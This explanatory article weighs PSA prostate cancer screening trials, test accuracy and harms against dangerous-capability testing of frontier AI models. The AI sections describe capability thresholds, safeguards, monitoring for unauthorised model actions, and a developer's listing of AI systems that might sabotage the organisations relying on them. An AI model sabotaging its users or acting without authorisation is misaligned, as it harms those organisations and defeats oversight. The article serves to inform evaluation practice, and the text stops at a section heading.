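# PSA screening as a template for testing AI models for dangerous capabilities

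## What is being compared?

Prostate cancer screening uses a blood test to look for cancer in men who feel well. The test measures prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that the prostate makes, and doctors have used it for screening since the late 1980s. Screening prevents some deaths, but it also raises many false alarms and finds many cancers that would never have harmed the patient, so doctors now often order a second test before a biopsy.

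Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models face a similar problem. Before they release a model, they test whether it could help someone do things such as make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. A worrying result sometimes leads to slower and more expensive tests. Nobody appears to have published a detailed comparison of the two practices, so the parallels are suggestions, and some look weaker than others.

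### The prostate and the PSA test

The prostate is a male reproductive gland below the bladder. Prostate cancer is the most common cancer in British men, with about 55,000 new cases a year, and only lung cancer kills more of them, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *Prostate Cancer Screening Economic Model* (2026). The committee advises British ministers on which screening programmes to offer. But many prostate cancers grow so slowly that the man dies of something else first. Nearly eight in ten men live ten years or more after diagnosis, and about three quarters of deaths from the disease occur at 75 or older.

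Both healthy and cancerous prostate cells make PSA, and a little of it normally leaks into the blood. An enlarged, inflamed or infected prostate leaks more, as Macmillan Cancer Support explains in *PSA test*, and harmless enlargement raises the level more often than cancer does. Levels also rise with age. The US National Cancer Institute's fact sheet *Prostate-Specific Antigen (PSA) Test* lists vigorous cycling, ejaculation and a recent biopsy among the temporary causes of a raised level, while some drugs for an enlarged prostate lower it.

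No PSA level separates men with prostate cancer from men without it, although the chance of cancer rises with the level. American doctors generally treat a level above 4.0 nanograms per millilitre as abnormal, though some use 2.5 for younger men and 5 for older ones. Doctors must choose a cut-off, and a lower one catches more cancers but also gives more healthy men a false alarm.

When a man's PSA is raised, the doctor may first repeat the blood test after six to eight weeks, since a passing infection could explain the original reading. If the level stays high, the usual next step in Britain is magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), a scan that can show suspicious areas in the prostate. If the scan gives reason for a biopsy, a doctor pushes hollow needles through the wall of the rectum or the skin in front of it and takes several tissue samples, which a pathologist examines under a microscope.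 Biopsies can cause pain, bleeding and serious infection, so there is good reason to spare men who do not need one. The MRI is a second-stage test, given only to men with a raised PSA and used to help decide who goes on to the more harmful biopsy. Some doctors still skip the MRI and send these men straight to biopsy.

If the pathologist finds prostate cancer, they assign it to one of five grade groups to estimate how dangerous it is. The highest two groups suggest an aggressive and possibly fast-growing tumour, and the lowest two suggest a slow-growing one. A cancer is called clinically significant if doctors judge that its grade makes it likely to cause harm if untreated. The UK National Screening Committee warns that grade is an imperfect predictor and that some high-grade cancers never progress to severe disease.

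Treatment means surgery, radiotherapy, hormone therapy or chemotherapy, all of which have side effects, some permanent. Men with less threatening cancers may have active surveillance instead. In the pathway the committee describes, they have a PSA test every three to four months in the first year, a rectal examination at twelve months and another scan at twelve to eighteen months. Surveillance delays treatment, perhaps indefinitely, and the man lives knowing that he has cancer.

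### Screening and diagnosis

Doctors use the PSA test to follow up symptoms such as blood in the urine, and to watch for the return of a treated cancer. It counts as screening only when the man has no sign of the disease. The British government's guide *NHS screening explained* compares screening to a sieve. Most people pass through, meaning they have a low chance of having the condition, and those who remain are offered further investigation.

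A diagnostic test, unlike a screening test, should establish whether the disease is present, as a basis for decisions about treatment. It is used in people who have symptoms or whom a screening test has flagged (HealthKnowledge, *Differences between screening and diagnostic tests and case finding*). The boundary is less sharp than this suggests. AFMC's *Screening*, a chapter of a Canadian public-health primer, bases the distinction on how likely the disease was before the test. A man with symptoms already has a raised chance of cancer, whereas a man who answers a screening invitation has roughly the average chance for his age. The textbook chapter *Screening Tests* argues that false positives and the harms of treatment therefore weigh more heavily in screening than in the care of sick people.

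### Four measures of a test

Suppose a doctor tests 1,000 men, of whom 100 have prostate cancer. These numbers are illustrative.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 720 of 900, or 80%. The 180 healthy men the test flagged are false positives, and the 10 men whose cancer it missed are false negatives.

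A man flagged by a PSA test wants to know how likely he is to have cancer. This probability is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true cases. In the table it is 90 of 270, or one in three.

Now make the cancer ten times rarer and leave the test exactly as it was. Only 10 of the 1,000 men have cancer, and the test flags 9 of them. It also flags a fifth of the 990 healthy men, which makes 198 false positives. The positive predictive value drops to 9 of 207, or about 4%, although sensitivity and specificity have not moved. In general, if *p* is the share of people who have the condition,

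positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

When *p* is small, false positives far outnumber true positives unless specificity is very close to 100%.

Published false-positive figures for PSA depend on which men are in the denominator. The UK National Screening Committee puts false positives at about 72% of men with a raised PSA, which implies a positive predictive value of about 28%. The National Cancer Institute puts them at 6% to 7% of all men who take the test in a given round. These figures are consistent, since the institute also estimates that about a quarter of men who have a biopsy for a raised PSA have cancer, which is close to the committee's 28%. The committee estimates that as many as one in seven men with prostate cancer may have a normal PSA, which would put sensitivity at around 85%. None of these figures shows the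 harm of overdiagnosis, which is the detection of a real cancer that would never have troubled the man, because such cases are counted as true positives in the top left-hand cell of the table.

### Testing a model for dangerous capabilities

The AI models are large computer programs, trained on enormous amounts of text and code, that can answer questions, write software and, with suitable tools, carry out long tasks by themselves. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether such a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines severe harm in its safety plan, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

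*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tests models for dangerous capabilities. The researchers first work out how a disaster could plausibly happen, including who might attempt to cause it and what a model would have to contribute. They then write tasks that stand in for that contribution and measure how well the model does on them. Usually they aim to show that the model lacks the ability, in which case it needs no special protection. Because no responsible tester would ask for a working weapon, the tasks are proxies, as PSA is.

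These evaluations test what a model can do, not whether it behaves as its makers intend. An obedient model can still be dangerous if a criminal uses it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a skill dangerous only if it materially weakens a barrier on a credible path to harm. For example, a model may explain uranium enrichment very well, but that does not give its user the centrifuges needed to do it.

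OpenAI and Google both test in three main areas:

- **Biological and chemical weapons.** OpenAI's questions cover five stages in the making of a biological weapon, from the idea to the release, and include how to fix problems in laboratory work.
- **Cyber-attack.** Testers see whether a model can find flaws in software and write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of such flaws.
- **Autonomous AI research.** A model that could do the work of AI researchers might speed up the arrival of every other danger.

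The lists differ in a few entries. Google also tests for large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them.

### Capability thresholds and what follows from them

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and most of them contain such thresholds. OpenAI has two in each area, "High" and "Critical". For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to people with only basic training who want to make a known weapon, and Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly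 dangerous new one. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace and automation is a plausible cause.

These describe what a model could bring about in the world, which is not quite what a test score measures. Developers therefore also set scores that trigger a closer look. OpenAI calls them "indicative thresholds". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls them "alert thresholds", which may also draw on expert opinion, and Google designs them to give some warning before a model reaches the level that matters. The closer look may involve outside experts, laboratory studies or an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without help from an AI model. People then have to weigh the evidence. At OpenAI, a group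 of company leaders does this and makes a recommendation to senior management. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

When a developer concludes that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it adds safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained program, because a thief who copied them could remove the other protections. Others control how the model is used. The developer may train it to refuse harmful requests, monitor what people ask of it, or restrict its riskier abilities to approved users. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model rated High, and even during development for one rated Critical.

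OpenAI first applied its Critical rating in 2026, to a model called Astra. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. Further testing showed that Astra had reached that level. It scored 100% on an exploit-writing benchmark, and in expert-led assessments it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, confirmed the rating and reported that OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. OpenAI released Astra two days later. According to the company's *Safety overview* (2026), the protections included stronger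 resistance to misuse and monitoring for unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers first.

### The proposed correspondence

In the table below, the disease corresponds to a level of ability. The PSA cut-off corresponds to an alert score rather than to the capability threshold, because a man can be above the cut-off without having cancer, and a model can exceed an alert score without having the ability that worries its developer. A question mark means the pairing looks doubtful from the start. The first row has one partly because a model's results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most it can do.

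| Prostate screening | AI evaluation | Doubtful? |
|---|---|---|
| A man without symptoms | A model before release | ? |
| PSA blood test | Automated test battery | |
| PSA cut-off | Score that calls for a closer look | |
| Second-stage test, such as MRI | Expert assessment or human trial | |
| Biopsy | The most conclusive test available | ? |
| Clinically significant cancer | Ability at or above a capability threshold | |
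| Treatment or active surveillance | Safeguards | ? |
| Death from prostate cancer | Large-scale harm | ? |

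## How much good and how much harm does PSA screening do?

Most of what doctors know about PSA screening and deaths comes from three large randomised trials, one European, one British and one American. Chance decides which men in a randomised trial are offered a test, so the groups should otherwise be alike and researchers can attribute a later difference in deaths to the offer. Franco, Hwang and Jung (2026) updated the review of this evidence for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research. Their review, *Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test for prostate cancer screening*, covers six trials with 789,086 men, 85% of whom were in the three large trials.

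### The European trial

The European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer (ERSPC) began in 1993 and ran in eight countries. Its main analysis covers about 162,000 men aged 55 to 69. According to The ASCO Post's *Extended ERSPC Analysis Demonstrates Long-Term Mortality Benefit of PSA Screening*, the researchers offered 72,888 of these men two to eight PSA tests and did not invite the other 89,348 for screening.

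Most centres tested men every four years, but Sweden tested every two and Belgium every seven, as Hugosson, Roobol and colleagues (2019) explain in *A 16-yr Follow-up of the European Randomized study of Screening*. From 1996 most centres recommended a biopsy for men with a PSA level of 3.0 nanograms per millilitre or more. About 83% of the invited men took at least one test. The researchers left the French centres out of the combined analysis because too few of the men invited there took part. When a man with prostate cancer died, a committee that did not know which group he was in usually decided whether the cancer had killed him.

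*European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, October 2025) reported the 23-year results. The invited group had 13% fewer prostate cancer deaths, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) from 5% to 20%. The absolute risk of dying of prostate cancer fell by 0.22 percentage points. Screening prevented one death for every 456 men invited and for every 12 extra diagnoses, meaning diagnoses beyond those that 456 uninvited men would have had.

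These are averages over centres with quite different results. At 16 years, only Sweden and the Netherlands had a statistically significant reduction in prostate cancer deaths, of 37% and 33%. Both tested men more often than the average centre. *Variation in harms and benefits of prostate‐specific antigen screening for prostate cancer*, a review of the trials, reports that after 22 years the Swedish centre, Göteborg, had prevented one death for every 217 men invited and 9 diagnosed. More frequent testing may explain the better result, but countries were not randomly assigned a testing frequency, so the comparison between countries is weaker evidence than the comparison within each.

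### Relative and absolute reductions

After 23 years, prostate cancer had killed about 1.6% of the men not invited to screening and 1.4% of those invited, according to NEJM Clinician. The absolute reduction is the difference between these risks, 0.22 percentage points before rounding. The relative reduction is that difference as a share of the uninvited men's risk, roughly 13%. The number of men a programme must invite to prevent one prostate cancer death is 1 divided by the absolute reduction. That is 1 ÷ 0.0022, or about 455, which differs from the published 456 only because of rounding.

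A relative reduction is hard to interpret without the starting risk. If prostate cancer killed 16% of men not invited to screening instead of 1.6%, the same 13% reduction would prevent ten times as many deaths. A man deciding whether to have the test needs to know the absolute reduction.

Even so, doctors disagree about whether the absolute benefit is small. *The PSA Screening Test and Humility*, a Sensible Medicine essay by a doctor who is reluctant to take the test himself, rounds the number of men invited per death prevented to 500, which means 499 of them gain nothing from their invitation. In *Reconsidering the Trade-offs of Prostate Cancer Screening*, Shoag, Nyame and colleagues (2020) compare the trial's earlier 16-year result with breast cancer screening, where doctors must screen between 476 and 1,250 women, depending on age, to prevent one death over ten years. They also object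 to counting deaths alone, because cancer that has spread to the bones can cause years of pain and disability before it kills. Cochrane's *Is a blood test (PSA) an effective screening method for prostate cancer?*, a plain-language summary of the 2026 review, estimates that screening may spare 5 men in 1,000 a diagnosis of cancer that has spread. The reviewers have low confidence in that estimate, but if it is right, this is a bigger benefit than the two deaths prevented per 1,000 men.

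### Why the result improved with time

The table gives ERSPC's results at each stage, with deaths and diagnoses per 1,000 men. The first four rows come from Hugosson and colleagues. The last row combines figures from Roobol and colleagues, NEJM Clinician and Sensible Medicine.

| Years of follow-up | Prostate cancer deaths, uninvited | Prostate cancer deaths, invited | Extra diagnoses among invited men | Men invited per death prevented | Extra diagnoses per death prevented |
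|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 39 | 1,947 | 76 |
| 11 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 35 | 962 | 34 |
| 13 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 35 | 742 | 26 |
| 16 | 8.9 | 7.2 | 31 | 570 | 18 |
| 23 | 16 | 14 | 27 | 456 | 12 |

(For 16 years, Roobol and colleagues give 628 men invited instead of 570, and the same 18 diagnoses.)

The number of deaths prevented grew over time because prostate cancer usually takes a long time to kill. Half of the men in ERSPC were 60 or younger when they joined, while the median age at death from the disease is 80. Shoag and colleagues cite a study of men whose cancer was found without screening. The disease killed 15 per 1,000 of them a year over the first 15 years, and 44 per 1,000 a year after that. Nine years into ERSPC, most of the men whom screening would eventually save would still have been alive without it.

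Meanwhile the number of extra diagnoses shrank. Many of the cancers that screening found early would have been diagnosed later anyway, and the total among uninvited men began to catch up as they developed symptoms or had tests of their own. The last column is the product of the two before it, with the extra diagnoses taken as a share of the men invited. This gives 0.039 × 1,947 ≈ 76 at nine years and 0.027 × 456 ≈ 12 at 23 years.

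The relative reduction in prostate cancer deaths was about 20% up to 16 years but had dropped to 13% by 23 years. Anssi Auvinen, one of the trial's principal investigators, says in ecancer's *Study confirms sustained reduction in prostate cancer mortality with PSA screening* (2025) that the effect starts to fade once screening stops and has largely gone within nine years. The centres had stopped inviting men at ages between 67 and 78, so men were not screened for cancers that began later. In 2020 Shoag and colleagues projected, assuming the 20% reduction would last, that by 25 years screening would prevent one death for every 385 men and 11 extra diagnoses. Their estimate of extra diagnoses was close, but they probably overestimated how many deaths screening would prevent.

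### One invitation in Britain

Repeated testing is expensive, and British researchers wanted to know whether a single test would be enough. The Cluster Randomized Trial of PSA Testing for Prostate Cancer (CAP) allocated general practices, rather than individual men, to a screening group or a control group. It included 573 practices and about 415,000 men aged 50 to 69. The researchers invited men in the screening group to one PSA test and offered a biopsy to those with a level of 3.0 or more.

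*Effect of a Low-Intensity PSA-Based Screening Intervention on Prostate Cancer Mortality* (Martin, Donovan and colleagues, 2018) compared men who were invited to have a PSA test with men who were not. Only 36% of the invited men had the test. About 11% of those with a valid result had a raised PSA level that made them eligible for the next stage of the study, and 85% of these had a biopsy. After ten years, 4.3% of the invited group had been diagnosed with prostate cancer, compared with 3.6% of the other group, but there was no clear difference in deaths from the disease.

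A small difference in deaths had appeared by 15 years. *Prostate-Specific Antigen Screening and 15-Year Prostate Cancer Mortality*, by Martin, Turner and colleagues, found that 0.69% of the invited men and 0.78% of the others had died of prostate cancer. That is about one death prevented for every 1,100 men invited. The invitation also led to more diagnoses of low-grade cancer (2.2% against 1.6%), but not of the more dangerous grades.

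CAP measured the effect of sending a letter that most men ignored, so it understates the effect of the test on a man who takes it. Its result is still useful to a health service deciding whether to send such letters.

### A contaminated trial in America

The prostate part of the American Prostate, Lung, Colorectal and Ovarian (PLCO) trial began in the same year as ERSPC and seemed to contradict it. Between 1993 and 2001, ten centres recruited about 76,700 men aged 55 to 74. The researchers offered half of them annual PSA tests for six years, with a cut-off of 4 nanograms per millilitre, and annual rectal examinations for four. *Extended follow-up for prostate cancer incidence and mortality* (Pinsky, Miller and colleagues, 2018) reports 333 prostate cancer deaths in the screening group and 352 in the other group after almost 17 years. The reduction was 7%, but the confidence interval ran from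 a 19% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial could not show that screening had any effect.

However, PSA testing was already popular in America, and men in the control group could ask their own doctors for it, a problem called contamination. *Extended mortality results for prostate cancer screening in the PLCO trial* (Pinsky, 2016) estimates that 86% of the control group had at least one PSA test during the trial, compared with 99% of the screening group. In a typical year of the screening phase, 46% of the control group and 84% of the screening group had one.

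Contamination makes a trial understate the test's effect. Suppose PSA testing cuts a man's risk of dying of prostate cancer by 20%, and 84% of the screening group and 46% of the control group get this protection. If 100 men in each group would have died without any testing, about 83 die in the screening group and 91 in the control group. The trial measures a reduction of 8%, but it would have measured 17% if no one in the control group had been tested. Halving the measured effect also roughly quadruples the number of men a trial needs to detect it. This calculation is crude, because a man tested every other year may get more than half the protection of a man tested annually, but it shows how a useful test could produce a result like PLCO's.

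Shoag and colleagues conclude that PLCO cannot be used to compare screening with no screening. The trial compared an organised programme with the haphazard testing that American men were already having, and found no added benefit from the programme. *Prostate Cancer Screening in Contemporary Era*, a review of the trials, reports modelling in which screening would have reduced prostate cancer deaths in PLCO by 27% to 32% if fewer men in the control group had been tested. Modelling is weaker evidence than a trial, but it suggests that the American and European results are compatible.

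Contamination may not explain the whole difference between the trials. Andriole, Crawford and colleagues (2012) point out in *Prostate Cancer Screening in the Randomized Prostate, Lung, Colorectal, and Ovarian Cancer* that ERSPC's screened patients were more likely than its control patients to be treated at an academic hospital. Among men with high-risk cancer that had not spread, those in the control group were also less likely to have surgery. Some of the European benefit could therefore come from better treatment. In PLCO, the two groups had much the same treatment. Even so, the American testing rates are enough reason not to take PLCO as evidence that screening fails.

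This affects how researchers should combine the trials. *The Benefits and Harms of Screening for Prostate Cancer in Adults*, a systematic review, pools all three and estimates that screening prevents about one prostate cancer death per 1,000 men invited. Franco and colleagues use only ERSPC for this outcome, which they consider the most trustworthy trial, and estimate that it prevents two. Their choice seems better for a programme of repeated tests, because the pooled figure averages the effects of repeated testing, a single invitation, and organised testing in a population that was already having tests.

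### Deaths from all causes

No trial has shown that PSA screening makes men live longer. In ERSPC, about 49% of the men in each group died of something other than prostate cancer within 23 years, and the two groups' curves for deaths from all causes are identical. Sensible Medicine concludes that finding prostate cancer does not prolong life.

The trial was too small to support that conclusion. If screening prevents 2.2 prostate cancer deaths per 1,000 men and doesn't change deaths from other causes, total deaths should fall from about 500 per 1,000 to about 498. In a trial of ERSPC's size, chance alone commonly moves the total by two or three per 1,000 in either direction. A standard calculation suggests researchers would need about 1.6 million men, ten times as many as ERSPC had, to detect the difference reliably.

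Pooling the trials does not settle the question either. Franco and colleagues estimate that screening prevents 5 deaths from all causes per 1,000 men (range 0 to 15), but they have low confidence in the figure. Only 2 of those 5 deaths are from prostate cancer, and it is hard to see how screening could prevent the other 3, so part of the estimate is probably due to chance or bias.

The trials give little support to the idea that deaths from biopsies and surgery cancel out the benefit of screening. The CAP researchers counted deaths caused by a biopsy or by treatment as prostate cancer deaths, so the trial's result already includes them. There were 8 such deaths in the invited group and 7 in the slightly larger control group.

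### The harms

Far more men suffer non-fatal harms, starting with those caused by the test's errors. According to the UK National Screening Committee, about 72% of raised results are false positives, and the test misses about 15% of cancers. Similarly, doctors in ERSPC performed more than 20,000 biopsies to find about 5,000 cancers, so three biopsies in four found none. False alarms also build up when a programme repeats the test. About 16% of the men had a raised PSA at their first test, according to ecancer, but by the end of screening 28% of participants had had at least one raised result.

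A false positive can mean weeks of worry and an unnecessary biopsy. Cochrane found no evidence in the six trials on how often screening leads to a serious infection or a hospital admission. The researchers did not systematically collect this information, so the trials are a much better guide to the benefits of screening than to its harms.

The worst of the lasting harm comes from treatment. The committee gives these figures for men who have surgery or radiotherapy:

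| | Surgery, after six months | Radiotherapy, after six months | Either treatment, after six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty controlling the bladder | 71% | 38% | not given |
| Moderate to severe urinary incontinence | 19% | 6% | 5–13% |
| Moderate or severe erectile dysfunction | 66% | 48% | 36–50% |
| Bowel problems | 3% | 5% | 2–4% |

The definitions differ slightly between the two dates. For example, the six-year column includes any erectile problem but, among bowel problems, only incontinence. Many men clearly improve after the first months, but a large minority do not.

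Treatment did not cause all of these problems, since erectile dysfunction is common in older men anyway. To isolate the effect of treatment, Shoag and colleagues use ProtecT, a British trial that compared surgery and radiotherapy with monitoring. After two years, surgery had led to one more case of erectile dysfunction than monitoring did for every 4 men treated, and one more case of urinary incontinence for every 5. Radiotherapy caused fewer problems, with one extra case of erectile dysfunction for every 8 men and one of incontinence for every 143.

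### An account per 1,000 men

The next table shows the benefits and harms for 1,000 men invited to repeated screening and 1,000 men not invited. The figures come from ERSPC, except for those in the last two rows, which come from applying the ProtecT ratios to the 27 additional men diagnosed, assuming they all had surgery.

| Per 1,000 men | Invited | Not invited | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take at least one test in the programme | 830 | – | Hugosson and colleagues |
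| Have at least one raised PSA | 230 | – | Hugosson and colleagues |
| Have at least one biopsy after a raised PSA | 210 | – | Hugosson and colleagues |
| Have a biopsy, but screening never finds cancer | 140 | – | Calculated from Hugosson and colleagues |
| Learn that they have prostate cancer | 140 | 120 | The ASCO Post |
| Die of prostate cancer | 14 | 16 | NEJM Clinician |
| Die of something else | 490 | 490 | Sensible Medicine |
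| Develop erectile dysfunction from extra treatment | up to 7 more | – | Calculated from Shoag and colleagues |
| Develop urinary incontinence from extra treatment | up to 5 more | – | Calculated from Shoag and colleagues |

The first four rows describe the screening and use the 16-year data. The next three cover 23 years. The difference in diagnoses is 27 per 1,000, but rounding makes it look smaller. Cochrane's *Screening modestly reduces prostate cancer deaths* gives 36, probably because the reviewers applied the 30% rise in the rate of diagnosis to a starting risk of 12%.

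The estimates in the last two rows are rough. They would be lower if some of the 27 men chose radiotherapy or active surveillance, as many now do. But they leave out men whose cancer would have been found anyway and who live with the side effects for longer because of screening. The table has no row for missed cancers because the trial recommended biopsies mainly to men with a raised PSA, so it could not count the cancers in everyone else.

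Of 1,000 men invited to screening, about 2 avoid death from prostate cancer, an extra 27 are diagnosed with it, and 140 have a biopsy that finds no cancer. Whether screening is worthwhile depends on how much a man minds each outcome, and official bodies reached conflicting conclusions in 2026. ERSPC tested an older form of screening, in which a raised PSA normally led straight to a biopsy. A programme starting today would probably do less harm, with an MRI scan before any biopsy and wider use of active surveillance, but nobody has followed such a programme for 23 years.

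### How researchers came to know this

Randomisation gave the researchers a fair comparison. Men who ask for a PSA test may differ from other men in wealth, health and family history, and any of these could affect how long they live. The comparison was much weaker in PLCO because many men in the control group also got the test.

The trials also had an outcome that could be counted, because the countries concerned record almost every death. The CAP researchers lost track of only 639 of their men, or 0.15%. It is harder to decide whether prostate cancer caused a death, so the trials used committees that did not know who had been invited to screening.

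Finally, judging screening required long follow-up. At nine years, ERSPC's figures implied 76 extra diagnoses for each death prevented, and a government deciding from those figures could reasonably have rejected screening. Cochrane's reviewers concluded in 2013 that screening did not significantly reduce prostate cancer deaths. They changed their minds in 2026, mostly because the trials had by then followed the men for long enough.

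Nobody appears to have checked a dangerous-capability evaluation of an AI model against later harm in this way. There is no randomised control group of models released without testing, and the disasters the tests are meant to prevent are too rare to measure a rate.

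## How much does a second test help in prostate screening?

In ERSPC, a raised PSA normally led straight to a biopsy, and three in four biopsies found no cancer. Doctors now have several tests they can use after a raised PSA to help decide whether to do a biopsy. Each test spares some men a biopsy but misses some cancers that a biopsy would have found.

Most studies call a cancer clinically significant if it is in grade group 2 or higher. *Early Detection of Prostate Cancer* (Wei, Barocas and colleagues, 2023; amended 2026), the guideline of the American Urological Association and the Society of Urologic Oncology (AUA/SUO), uses the same definition. Men with a grade group 1 cancer very rarely die of it.

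### Repeating the PSA test

The simplest second test is another PSA test with the same cut-off. Wei and colleagues estimate that 25% to 40% of newly raised levels are back to normal at the retest. PROBASE is a German trial that offers men screening from the age of 45. *Prostate Cancer Screening in Young Men* reports that a repeat test two weeks later in that trial cut the number of men at or above 3.0 nanograms per millilitre by 46%, to 186.

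A repeat test removes temporary errors, such as those caused by a urinary infection or a recent catheter. (Wei and colleagues doubt that cycling changes the PSA level much, though the National Cancer Institute lists it as a cause.) It doesn't help a man whose PSA is high because his prostate is large, since it will be just as large in two months. A normal repeat result doesn't rule out cancer either, because some men with cancer have a PSA below the cut-off.

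### Blood panels

Most PSA in the blood is attached to other proteins, but some circulates freely, and laboratories can measure the free share as well as the total. The free share tends to be lower in men with cancer. Doctors commonly treat a free share below 10% as worrying and one above 25% as reassuring.

Researchers often summarise such a test by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen man with significant cancer has a more worrying result than a randomly chosen man without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In one study that Wei and colleagues cite, total PSA had an AUC of 0.55 and the free share 0.66. Such studies usually enrol men whose PSA is already raised, and this narrower range of values makes total PSA less useful for telling them apart. The AUC doesn't show how many biopsies a doctor could skip, because that depends on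 the cut-off.

The Prostate Health Index (PHI) adds a precursor form of PSA, called p2PSA, and combines three measurements in one formula:

PHI = (p2PSA ÷ free PSA) × √(total PSA).

A higher index means a higher risk, but doctors have not agreed on a single cut-off. *Biomarkers for Prostate Cancer* cites a meta-analysis in which the index was about as accurate as the four-kallikrein panel, or 4Kscore, at detecting high-grade cancer.

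The 4Kscore combines a man's age with his levels of total PSA, free PSA, another form called intact PSA, and human kallikrein 2, which belongs to the same family of proteins as PSA, the kallikreins. Some versions also use the results of a rectal examination and any earlier biopsy. The score estimates the probability of significant cancer, and screening trials usually send men for an MRI if it is 7.5% or higher.

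The main American validation study of the 4Kscore covered 1,012 men at 26 centres, who all had a biopsy whatever their score. *Emerging tools for the early detection of prostate cancer* reports that a cut-off of 6% would have avoided 307 biopsies and delayed the diagnosis of 13 of the 232 significant cancers. The review also describes a retrospective study of 1,111 men that used a cut-off of 8%. Two more studies come from Göteborg-2, a Swedish screening trial, and count only cancers found by sampling suspicious areas on an MRI. *Performance of 4Kscore as a Reflex Test to Prostate-specific Antigen* (Josefsson, Månsson and colleagues, 2024) covers men with a PSA of 3.0 or more, and *4Kscore as a Pre-MRI Reflex Test* (Möller, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) covers men just below that level.

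| Study | Men | 4Kscore cut-off | Biopsies avoided | Significant cancers missed or delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American validation | 1,012 | 6% | 30% | 13 of 232 (6%) |
| Retrospective study | 1,111 | 8% | 23% | 13 (4%) |
| Josefsson and colleagues | 571 | 7.5% | 28% | 2 of 54 (4%) |
| Möller and colleagues | 555 | 7.5% | 67% | 12 of 27 (44%) |

Josefsson and colleagues also estimate that the panel would have avoided 41% of MRI scans and 23% of low-grade diagnoses. The men would not have needed another visit, because a laboratory can run the panel on the blood left over from the PSA test.

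*Biomarkers of Aggressive Prostate Cancer at Diagnosis* reports that a higher cut-off of 9% in the American study would have avoided 43% of biopsies and delayed the diagnosis of a significant cancer in 2.4% of patients. That rate is lower than 13 of 232, probably because it has a different denominator. If it refers to all 1,012 men, about 24 diagnoses would have been delayed, or one in ten of the significant cancers.

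Stockholm3, the most elaborate of these panels, combines PSA with several other proteins, more than 200 genetic variants, age, family history and any earlier biopsy. *Stockholm3-magnetic resonance imaging population-based prostate cancer screening study* (Palsdottir, Micoli and colleagues, 2026) compared it with PSA in 12,670 men, 443 of whom were diagnosed with significant cancer within two years. At a cut-off of 11, Stockholm3 missed 43 of the 443, while PSA at 3.0 missed 116. The number of false alarms was almost the same, at 1,289 for Stockholm3 and 1,203 for PSA.

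All these men had both tests, so the study evaluates Stockholm3 as an alternative to PSA rather than as a second stage after it. Only about a quarter of the men invited took part. Josefsson and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which using Stockholm3 instead of PSA to choose men for MRI led to 36% fewer scans but only 8% fewer biopsies.

Wei and colleagues pooled studies of blood and urine panels. On average, the panels would reduce biopsies by 35% and miss 9% of significant cancers.

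### MRI

Radiologists score an MRI scan from 1 to 5 on the PI-RADS scale, and most trials treat a score of 3 or more as suspicious. Wei and colleagues summarise a Cochrane analysis of 18 studies in which MRI had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 37% for significant cancer. So about six in ten men without significant cancer would still have a biopsy.

The score is more informative than a simple pass or fail. Pooling 23 studies, Wei and colleagues found significant cancer in 7% of cases with a score of 1 or 2, 11% of those with a 3, 37% of those with a 4 and 70% of those with a 5. A cut-off of 4 would therefore avoid many fruitless biopsies. *Ongoing and completed clinical trials on prostate cancer screening using MRI* (Wallström, Jäderling and colleagues, 2026) reports that this cut-off raised specificity from 28% to 88% among the young men in PROBASE.

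But the accuracy of MRI depends heavily on who reads the scan. Expert radiologists in PROBASE detected 79% of the significant cancers with the cut-off at 4, while local radiologists detected only 55%. A hospital that adopts MRI because of published trials may therefore get less accurate readings than the trials did.

The scan also measures the prostate's volume, so doctors can calculate PSA density, the PSA level divided by the volume. This helps with the most common false alarm, a large healthy prostate, which makes a lot of PSA but has a low PSA density. Wei and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 72 studies on skipping the biopsy when the MRI score is 3 or less and the PSA density is low. With a density limit of 0.10, doctors would avoid 30% of unnecessary biopsies and still detect 97% of significant cancers. With a limit of 0.15, they would avoid 48% and detect 95%.

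MRI also improves the biopsy. In a systematic biopsy, a doctor takes ten or more samples spread across the gland and may miss the tumour. After an MRI, the doctor can aim at the suspicious area. In PRECISION, a trial of 500 men, the MRI pathway found significant cancer in 38% of men, compared with 26% for systematic biopsy. The MRI pathway also found insignificant cancer in fewer men, 9% compared with 22%.

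### The arithmetic of two tests in a row

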